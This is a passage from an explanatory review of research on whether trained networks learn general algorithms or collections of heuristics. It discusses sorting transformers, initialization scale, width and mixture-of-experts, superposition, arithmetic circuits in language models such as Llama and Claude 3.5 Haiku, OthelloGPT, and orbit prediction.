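In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the random seed could determine which of two solutions a network near the lower threshold learned. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of starting weights in detail in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. The networks received the numbers in random order, with no information about each number's position. Training used new lists throughout, and every network saw the same lists in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

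The networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly and reached almost zero loss, but some had learned a one-stage solution and others a two-stage solution. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer, the one-stage networks still sorted perfectly, while the two-stage networks got almost no list right. With that layer on, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect on lists longer than 16, and the one-stage networks failed.

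In the one-stage solution, attention picks a few candidates for the next number, usually including the right one, and the later parts of the network choose among them. This works when the numbers are well spread out but fails on consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, even when the list has the usual 16 numbers.

Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together. If the numbers run from 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16, about 2 in a list of 128, and exactly 1 in a list of all 256. The weakness is already present at the training length, but random lists almost never expose it. A random list of 32 has about a 1 in 10<sup>39</sup> chance of being consecutive. On consecutive lists of that length, one-stage networks trained on lists of 32 predicted only 89 per cent of the next numbers correctly, while two-stage networks predicted them all.

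In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer can handle small gaps on its own, and the second matters more for large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer seems to give the second an upper bound on the next number, so the second has fewer numbers to choose from. At typical gaps, the second layer paid most attention to the right number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first. When the lists were eight times the training length, the first layer of two-stage networks still paid noticeable attention to only 3.1 numbers on average, compared with 8.7 in one-stage networks.

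In this task, dividing the work did not make a solution less general. The two-stage network divides the cases between two parts, somewhat as experts would, yet it is the one that handles longer lists. The one-stage network applies a single procedure to every list and fails when the numbers are too close together. The two solutions therefore don't fit neatly into the categories of algorithm and heuristic.

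### The reversal for minimum-finding

The pattern reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to output only the smallest number in a list. One-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in a list of 16 and common in a long one. They did better on some lists with repeated numbers, but this mattered less as the lists grew. A third task, paying out an amount by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits, resembled sorting. But networks trained on it varied continuously in how much they relied on the second layer, and this reliance predicted their performance less well.

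How well a solution generalises therefore depends on which inputs it gets wrong and whether longer lists contain more of them, rather than on its number of stages. In a further sorting experiment, the one-stage networks also handled longer lists when each layer had two attention heads instead of one.

The training data can also remove the weakness. One-stage networks trained on lists of 64 elements made no errors when sorting fully consecutive lists, because small gaps were common in their training data. But networks trained on longer lists had more trouble with very large gaps, which had become rare in the training data.

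### Steering the result

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the sorting solution in advance by changing the size of the starting weights in each layer. The table shows the results for 100 random starts in each condition, with numbers from 1 to 128.

| Starting scale, first layer | Starting scale, second layer | Networks with a two-stage solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
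| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A likely reason is that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts larger develops useful behaviour first. If the first layer learns to sort on its own, little error remains to train the second. Circuits for Markov chains compete in the same way. Here, a difference of 20 or 30 per cent in starting scale was enough to decide the outcome, although the possible solutions, and therefore their volumes, were the same in all three conditions.

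The overall scale of the starting weights also matters, but smaller is not always better. In the sorting experiments, when both layers started with very small weights, about half the networks learned each solution, and with very large weights nearly all learned the one-stage solution. In between, the result changed unpredictably with the scale. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, found that on tasks that combine several simple operations, the overall scale was critical to whether transformers learned the operations or memorised the results. Saxe and colleagues found that shared pathways generalised only when the starting weights were small.

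### Why small weights can line up

In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) proved how starting from small weights determines which solution the network learns in a very simple case. The target is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so it depends only on how far the input lies along one direction. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative.

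With two neurons, the only arrangement that fits exactly has one neuron pointing along the target direction and the other pointing the opposite way. With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements fit exactly. For example, if the target direction is east, one pair of neurons can measure distance along the line to the north-east and another pair can measure distance along the line to the south-east. The north and south parts cancel, so the sum depends only on the distance east. Every such arrangement has zero loss, so if training started at one, gradient descent would stay there.

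Yet SGD from small enough starting weights brings every neuron close to the target direction or its opposite, however wide the network is. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the error is almost the whole target, and it pulls each neuron towards one of the two directions, whichever way the neuron points. The part of the neuron along that direction grows exponentially while the rest hardly changes. By the time the neurons are large enough to affect one another's training, they are nearly in line, and the proof shows that they stay that way.

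The starting weights also determine how much each neuron contributes to the network's output. If two neurons point the same way, but the part of the weights that grows during training starts out twice as large in one as in the other, that neuron ends up contributing about four times as much. In one run with 1,000 neurons, all of them were within about three degrees of their final directions after about 4,300 steps, but the network didn't fit the target closely until about step 6,400.

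This is strong evidence that training can favor one arrangement over others with the same loss. It is weaker evidence about algorithms and heuristics, because every arrangement computes the same function on every input. Tsikouras and colleagues also leave larger starting weights and more complicated targets as open problems.

### Causes and companions

The experiments on starting weights give the most direct evidence of cause. Gatmiry and colleagues trained every sorting network on the same data, and changing only the starting weights changed the solution. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 networks whose random seeds set both their starting weights and the order of their training data. After a second round of training on a new task, the networks generalised very differently, even when their losses had been nearly equal at the end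 of the first round. The experimenters then took ten seeds and paired the starting weights of each with the data orders of the other nine, which gave 90 new pairings. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other starting weights. Each pairing had only one run, but the results suggest that generalisation depends on the combination of starting weights and data order.

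Training data also has a causal effect, because networks learned a different solution when experimenters changed the mix of graphs or the number of tasks. It is harder to say which property of the data is responsible, since adding tasks simultaneously increases the amount to store, narrows the difference in loss and slows memorising. Only speed has been tested separately, when Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head and the threshold moved.

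Other properties are so far only known to correlate with the outcome. Among two-stage sorting networks trained on lists of four, those whose first layer attended more to the input at small gaps did better on long lists, with a correlation of 0.77. Nobody has changed that attention during training to see whether the networks then generalise better. Similarly, the complexity penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts behaviour well, but no experiment has made the memorised solution more complex while keeping its loss and learning speed the same.

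## Whether a larger network favours one algorithm or many experts

A wider network starts with more random weights, so it is more likely that some neurons begin close to a hard-to-find algorithm. But it also has room for many separate heuristics, which reduces the need for a compact solution. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and on whether the network gains width, depth or experts.

### More starting points

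Suppose a layer consists of independent blocks of neurons, and each block has a 0.001 chance of starting with weights from which gradient descent can reach a hard algorithm. With w blocks, the chance that at least one starts with such weights is 1 − 0.999<sup>w</sup>. The table compares this with the same calculation for an easy heuristic that has a 0.05 chance per block. Both per-block chances are illustrative.

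| Blocks | Hard algorithm | Easy heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A network with 100 blocks almost always learns the heuristic, so adding more blocks mainly raises the chance that one starts out well placed to learn the algorithm. That block may still fail to learn it, because heuristics that form first leave little gradient to train the block.

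Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed a similar idea, the lottery ticket hypothesis, in 2018. It holds that a large network contains a few small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", whose random starting weights happen to suit the task and which could learn it without the rest of the network. Edelman, Goel and colleagues applied the idea to the parity task in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023).

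In one version, each neuron starts with strong connections to just two random inputs. If there are 100 inputs and four of them matter, 6 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain only relevant inputs, so each neuron has a chance of about 0.0012 of starting with one of those pairs. A neuron that does has only two more inputs to find. Edelman and colleagues proved that this start reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants, but requires about 10,000 times as many neurons. Width can therefore replace data, but they also proved a limit on this kind of trade. For the hardest selection of inputs, the chance of success is at most roughly proportional to the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples.

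They then carried out about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets from 100 to a million examples. The correct output depended on only three or four of the 50 to 300 input bits. Wider networks succeeded more often, from fewer examples and in fewer steps, and extra width never lowered the success rate by more than chance could explain. Adding examples sometimes did so, but only in the narrower networks.

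To check whether lucky neurons were responsible, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on 50 inputs, five of which mattered. They kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. The five learned the task quickly. Most attempts with new random starting weights did much worse, so success depended on the starting weights and not just on the number of neurons.

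This is good evidence that width works as a parallel search. But parity has no useful heuristics, so the networks in these runs had no useful alternative to the hard algorithm.

### Room for many pieces

A small network may have room for a general procedure but not for hundreds of separate rules. A large one can hold more rules than its number of neurons suggests, because several computations can share the same neurons if few of those computations run at once. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

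Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel estimated how much fits in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They showed how to pack many small networks into a large one, and concluded that the number that fits grows with the large network's weights rather than its neurons. Some of their mathematics was wrong, because errors built up too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this with a different construction. If the large network is D neurons wide, each small circuit is d neurons wide and at most z circuits are active on any input, the number that fits is roughly

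T = D<sup>2</sup> / (z<sup>2</sup>d<sup>2</sup>),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose the large network is 1,000 times as wide as each circuit. It could hold 1,000 circuits if each had its own neurons. By the formula, it could hold 10,000 if ten are active at a time and a million if only one is. The advantage disappears when about 32 are active.

The 500 rules for adding numbers below 100 suit this scheme because only two of them apply to any one sum. By the formula, a layer 45 times as wide as a single rule could hold them all. Adding numbers below 1,000 takes about 40,000 rules, which would fit in a layer 400 times as wide as one rule. Doubling the width quadruples the number of rules that fit, so a wide network can hold a very large cluster.

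In practice the constants matter. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of a network whose weights were set by hand to carry out many small rotations. According to a comment on the post, the scheme worked when T(d/D)<sup>2</sup> was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. If the same limit applied to the 500 rules, the layer would have to be about 350 times as wide as one rule, which is only slightly narrower than it would be if each rule had its own neurons.

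Superposition lets circuits use fewer neurons, but it doesn't reduce the information needed to specify them. Every operation takes some information to specify, so the circuits must still have fewer weights in total than the large network. A cluster that takes 100 bits therefore remains larger than a 30-bit algorithm, even if it shares neurons with other circuits.

Depth makes circuits harder to pack into a network. Active circuits leak signals into inactive ones, and these signals become noise in the next layer. In the corrected construction, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so a network with one computational layer doesn't have to suppress them. This probably makes one-step heuristics easier to pack than algorithms with many steps. Deep circuits are still possible. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adds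 error-correcting layers that let a network of width d imitate a logic circuit of width about d<sup>1.5</sup>, which is about a million when d is 10,000.

These results concern what can fit in a network, which may differ from what training produces. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them zero or negligible. Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the right way to encourage such a construction.

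### How often training finds the general solution

A more direct test is to count how many training runs find the general solution at each network size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The networks wrote their answers from the last digit to the first and had hints that marked each digit's position. At each size, the researchers trained 200 networks that differed only in random seed.

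At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks doing well on longer numbers and others failing almost completely. The share of networks that reached at least 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually with width and depth. However, the most common result jumped from failure to success, so someone who trained one network at each size could easily conclude that the ability appears at a fixed size. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of the share of exact answers.

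A gradual rise with width fits the idea of parallel search. As depth increased, however, highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. In another task, networks trained to count from one number to another in up to 30 steps were tested on 60. One-layer networks were almost perfect at the trained length, but all failed at 60 steps, whatever their width. Extra width gives training more attempts at finding an algorithm, but only among those that fit within the available layers.

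The counting task also provides the clearest evidence that width can hurt. In four-layer networks, the share of successful runs first fell as width increased, then rose again. The successful networks kept improving, so only the chance of success had fallen. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. Moderate extra width may make room for rules that work only at the trained lengths, while much larger widths may make the general solution easier to find. Testing this would require looking inside the networks.

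Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, a task with a known general rule and a known heuristic. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the general rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. The heuristic is to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which gives an ungrammatical question. Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data.

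With three layers, most networks scored around 70 per cent on test sentences where the rules disagree, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent by following the general rule, and some scored 0 per cent by following the heuristic. Changing the other training sentences to favour the general rule led more networks to learn it, but some still learned the heuristic even with the most favourable mixture. In this case, the larger networks applied their rule more consistently, but the random seed still decided which rule each one learned.

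### When a router finds real clusters

In a mixture-of-experts architecture, a router weights each expert according to the input, which can produce functions that a fixed average cannot. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2025) compares mixtures of straight-line predictors with a Bayesian average of such predictors. Any weighted average of straight lines is also a straight line, but a router can follow a curve by using different lines for different inputs. In the experiments, the mixtures matched or beat the average on curved data, and their lead was largest with many experts on the most complicated curves.

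In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied whether training finds a useful division, using inputs made of several patches. One patch marks the input's cluster, and another carries that cluster's signal for the label, which is positive or negative. A third patch is a decoy carrying another cluster's signal with a random sign. The rest are noise.

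A single expert in this set-up scores each patch separately and adds up the scores. Suppose an input contains a positive signal for cluster 1 and a negative signal for cluster 2. The correct answer is positive if the marker indicates cluster 1 and negative if it indicates cluster 2, so marker 1 needs the higher score. If both signals change sign, marker 2 needs the higher score. Both conditions can't hold, so the expert gets at least one of the four combinations of signs and marker wrong. The decoy contradicts the real signal in half of all inputs, so when decoys are as strong as real signals, a single expert of any width has an error rate of at least one in eight.

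Chen and colleagues proved that a mixture of experts trained by gradient descent can reach near-zero error. At first, the router sends inputs to the experts almost evenly. Small differences in starting weights make each expert better at one cluster, and the router then learns to send it that cluster's inputs. In an experiment with four clusters, a single network with 128 filters (small pattern detectors) scored 72.7 per cent, and one with 512 filters scored 67.8 per cent. Eight experts with 128 filters in total averaged 99.99 per cent over ten runs.

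This is strong evidence that a router can find clusters in the data, but weaker evidence that a task needs separate experts. The limit on single networks applies only to those that score patches independently. A network that compared patches could follow one rule for every input, by reading the marker and then using the matching signal.

The benefit of using several experts also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a common image classifier scored 95.5 per cent alone and 95.3 per cent as a mixture of four experts. The single classifier scored 88.2 per cent and the mixture 92.6 per cent when the task was to tell whether a photograph had been rotated, where the images cluster naturally by kind of object.

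Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* how a single network can miss a pattern that every expert could learn. This can happen when the right answer in each of two clusters includes the same hidden function, added in one cluster and subtracted in the other. The two clusters' gradients for a shared neuron then point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. They proved that in such a case, an ordinary network with one hidden layer never learns the hidden function. Once a router separates the clusters, each expert trains on examples where the function has only one sign, so it can learn the function.

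The proof relies on an unusual training procedure. The experts train first, then the router takes a single step. The experts then start again from new random weights, and a final stage fits their output layer. Training all the parts together, as is usual, might not succeed.

In both proofs, extra experts raise the chance that every cluster gets one, because the starting weights determine which cluster each expert comes to handle. If eight experts each favoured one of four clusters at random, all four clusters would have an expert only 62 per cent of the time. With 32 experts, the figure would be over 99.9 per cent. Since Chen and colleagues' eight experts did well in all ten runs, the starting weights probably don't fix the division this rigidly in practice. In one run with perfect accuracy, four of the eight experts handled one cluster each and the other four received no inputs.

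### Memorising and reasoning

The number of experts needed to cover a task can grow quickly with the number of variables. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers the simplest experts, each of which always gives the same answer. A router can approximate any continuous function by using different experts in different regions. For a function of one variable that changes at a limited rate, using 100 experts one at a time guarantees a worst-case error 100 times smaller than using a single expert. For ten variables, the formula behind that guarantee gives no improvement from 100 experts, and it takes 1,024 to halve the error. A task with few variables therefore needs relatively few simple experts, but for a task with many variables, an algorithm that exploits the task's structure could be far smaller than the set of experts needed.

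Some designs also include shared experts, which process every input. He, Yang and colleagues show that shared experts can learn what all inputs have in common while the routed experts learn the local differences. Such a network could combine a general rule with local corrections. Their analysis is theoretical, however, and doesn't show that trained language models work this way.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared adding experts with adding width. In theory, a mixture of experts memorises very efficiently. Suppose a one-layer transformer of width 100 has to store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a million random sequences. An ordinary network needs about a million weights and uses all of them on every input. A mixture of 100 experts needs about as many in total but uses only about 10,000 on each input, ignoring constants and logarithms.

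Experts do not help in the same way with the simple problem of deciding whether two given nodes in a graph have a common neighbour. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a minimum width to solve this, however many experts it has, and that this width grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. If an ordinary network is 1,000 wide, a mixture of 100 experts with the same total number of weights is only about 100 wide, so it can fail where the ordinary network succeeds.

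Their experiments followed the same pattern. Adding experts helped networks memorise a phone book. It didn't help them find shortest paths in graphs, though making the networks wider did. Among language models trained on 65 billion tokens with the same total number of weights, mixtures of experts roughly matched ordinary models on factual knowledge but did worse on mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

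These results suggest that adding experts helps with stored pieces more than with general procedures. But the comparison holds the total number of weights fixed, so models with more experts are narrower. A mixture can also be wide and deep, so the results don't show that having experts prevents a model from learning an algorithm.

### Specialists and duplicates

Experts can also work together on every input. In a Soft mixture-of-experts, each expert receives its own weighted average of all the tokens, and the network blends the experts' outputs. *Beyond Parameter Count* (Chung, Malik and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single expert, however large, can't closely approximate a function as simple as the overall size of the input. Averaging the tokens discards information, but several experts receive different averages and so keep more of it. Splitting one large expert into several can therefore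 add ability as well as save computation, at least in this design. The proof leaves out the direct connections that normally carry the original input past the experts.

Chung and colleagues then tested whether the experts specialise. They trained networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts on handwritten digits, keeping the total number of weights the same. For each test image, they checked whether any quarter of the experts could give the right answer without the others.

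| Experts | Possible quarters | Some quarter is right | A random quarter is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 94.7% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 28 | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| 16 | 1,820 | 100% | 58.9% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that smaller, more numerous experts specialise more. But as the number of experts grows, the number of ways to choose a quarter of them rises from 4 to 1,820, and the search uses the correct label to pick the best quarter. If each quarter were right about half the time, independently of the others, at least one of 28 would almost always be right. The rising scores are therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

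A better test is to choose the experts without knowing the answer. Chung and colleagues did this by keeping the experts that the network weighted most heavily. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that keeping one eighth of the experts this way preserved 99 per cent of the full network's test accuracy on ImageNet. So most of the experts are unnecessary for any one image, but this doesn't show whether those left out have other skills or duplicate the ones in use. In language models, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that whole experts can overlap even where neurons specialise.

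## What has been found inside trained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from data made for it. Language models learn from a broad collection of text, and arithmetic is only a small part of what they learn. Researchers examining these models have found both narrow rules and mechanisms that many tasks share, sometimes in the same neurons.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

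In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To locate the arithmetic circuit, they ran a model on one prompt, such as 226 − 68, replaced the output of one component with its output on another, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the network's layers produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

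They then compared the sums that activated each neuron most strongly with the sums that fit a simple rule, such as having an answer that lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent. By this standard, 91 per cent of the important neurons followed at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less.

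On sums that Llama3-8B got wrong, more neurons applied on average than on sums it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker, so a shortage of rules does not explain the mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and switching off the relevant neurons destroyed accuracy at every stage. They found no sign that a different method came first or took over later, as one does in grokking.

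This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the sums their labels predict, but weaker evidence that no common formula connects them, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

### Rough and exact paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often matches a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthen which others, then tested the graph by suppressing features in the real model.

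For addition, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit exactly. The blogger ht0324, reviewing the paper, describes a feature that activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate in the nineties would then leave 95 as the only possible answer. The rules for 47 + 38 in the opening example combine in the same way.

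Other models seem to divide the work similarly. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic. Some of the model's layers used low-frequency waves to approximate the size of the answer, and others used high-frequency waves to find remainders. The paper also describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one symbol. This is closer to the method taught in school, although the circuits would still need some way to pass on carries.

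### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the same process as a single algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent.

In all three models, each number has a position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 7, 17 and 27, for example, share a point on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, much like small networks trained only on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the positions of both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then compute the position of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

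To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced its internal activity for one of the numbers with the activity that their formula predicts. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as copying in the real activity did. However, they could not isolate the step that combines two positions into one, and the position of the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

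### Whether the accounts conflict

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so the different conclusions cannot come only from different models. Much of the disagreement may be about the level of description. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a wave that peaks at sums of 4, 14, 24 and so on. A researcher looking for rules would label it "answers ending in 4". Another neuron's wave might repeat every 100 numbers. That neuron would be active over one broad stretch of answers below 100, and the researcher would label it with a range. One formula with different periods and starting points can therefore look like a long list of range rules and last-digit rules.

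Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit the description of both a general algorithm and shallow heuristics. They identified 28 such neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, which divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

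Each of these neurons multiplies two signals. On questions about times of day, one neuron has a signal that is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and another that is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Both conditions hold for only about one question in 25, so on its own this neuron looks like a narrow heuristic. But the other neurons with period 5 respond to other combinations, and when the network adds up all these outputs, the total points to the right place on the circle for every sum.

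The effect of removing part of the circuit also fits one algorithm better than separate cases. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14. Removing a rule that covered only certain sums would have affected only those sums.

The two accounts therefore seem largely compatible for addition, but less so for other operations. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for waves but considered waves only part of the mechanism, because they also found other kinds of rules, such as one for two equal numbers. On division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula did worse than a general statistical summary of the model's activity. Multiplication and division may depend on a looser collection of rules.

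Models trained on the same task can also learn different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether a model trained on addition from scratch represents numbers as waves depends on how the text is divided into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation the model learns.

### One adder for many questions

Llama-3.1-8B also uses the 28 neurons for questions that do not look like arithmetic, such as which month is six months after August. Feucht and colleagues found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could find the answer by moving halfway round. It handles weekdays and hours the same way. Almost every neuron that mattered for these questions was among the 28 that mattered for ordinary addition.

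They tested this by copying the internal signal from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model then usually gave the total as a number, such as 14, and never named a month. When the model had given the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the copied signal still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of tests. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

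Adjusting the circles directly changed the answer only when they were made about ten times stronger than normal, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the story compelling but incomplete. It suggests that models reuse the adder because they have a limited number of weights. If so, larger models should reuse it less, but this experiment covered only one model.

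In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The smallest model got 21 per cent of multiplications right in symbols and 73 per cent in code. But a small set of neurons was important in all three formats, and removing it hurt performance far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

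Naganna and colleagues corrected more than 97 per cent of Llama-3-8B's errors in addition and subtraction by copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from a format where the model succeeded to one where it failed. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The removal experiment is better evidence for this than the copying experiment, because these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity partly copies the answer.

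A shared circuit can still consist of heuristics. Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons using the same kinds of rule as Nikankin and colleagues, and found similar labels across the three formats. However, an average of only 31 per cent of the shared neurons, over the four operations, had exactly the same labels in all three. Either the neurons change their role somewhat or the labels describe them imperfectly.

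### Features common to several languages

A multilingual model could learn each fact and skill separately for every language, or learn them once and translate. Anthropic raises this question in its summary of the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this with requests for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to ht0324's review, they could replace "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another inside the model, and each replacement changed the answer as expected. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" took about four times the normal strength in every language. The model therefore seems to represent the operation, the word and the language separately, and to use the same representation of the operation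 in different languages.

Anthropic also reports that larger models share more of their features between languages. The proportion shared in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model. This fits the idea that larger models find more general solutions, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. A model could also use a separate collection of rules in each language to reach the same concept, so shared concepts don't show that it uses one general algorithm.

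Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use both a general route and a shortcut to answer the same question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. Alongside this two-step route, they found "shortcut" reasoning that led to Austin without the intermediate step.

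### Rules for Othello

Researchers can see such mixtures more clearly in the board game Othello because they know its rules exactly. OthelloGPT, a transformer with about 25 million parameters, learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the original version's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

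OthelloGPT first computes the state of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a simple linear formula recovered the contents of each square from the network's activity with over 99 per cent accuracy. The network then uses the board state to find legal moves, and this step looks much more like a cluster of heuristics.

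In Othello, a move is legal if a straight line from the chosen square crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. A program could check this with one procedure that steps outwards in each direction. OthelloGPT instead has neurons that respond to particular lines. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. The answers explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

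The researchers then switched off the neurons for detecting one line that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of test positions, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons' effect therefore depends on which line makes the move legal, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that it is legal.

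A list of rules works better for Othello than for addition. On the standard board, only 960 combinations of square, direction and number of opposing discs can make a move legal, and two layers of the network contain 4,096 neurons, so the network could store a rule for every combination. These rules would give the right answer in every legal game and fail only on a larger board, which never appears in the training data.

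### Whether a model of orbits learned Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts a system accurately has learned the laws behind it. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

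The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best matched the predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, and the formula was different each time. In one sample's formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses and positions. They conclude that the transformer behaves as though it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

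The experiment shows convincingly that the transformer didn't carry Newton's law over to the new task, but it gives less evidence about what the transformer had learned instead. When predictions are poor, a formula search can fit different noise in each sample, so finding five strange formulas doesn't necessarily mean the network contains five different rules.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they further trained an Othello network to draw the board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept the distinctions their original task required and neglected others.

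Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so two neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own small errors.

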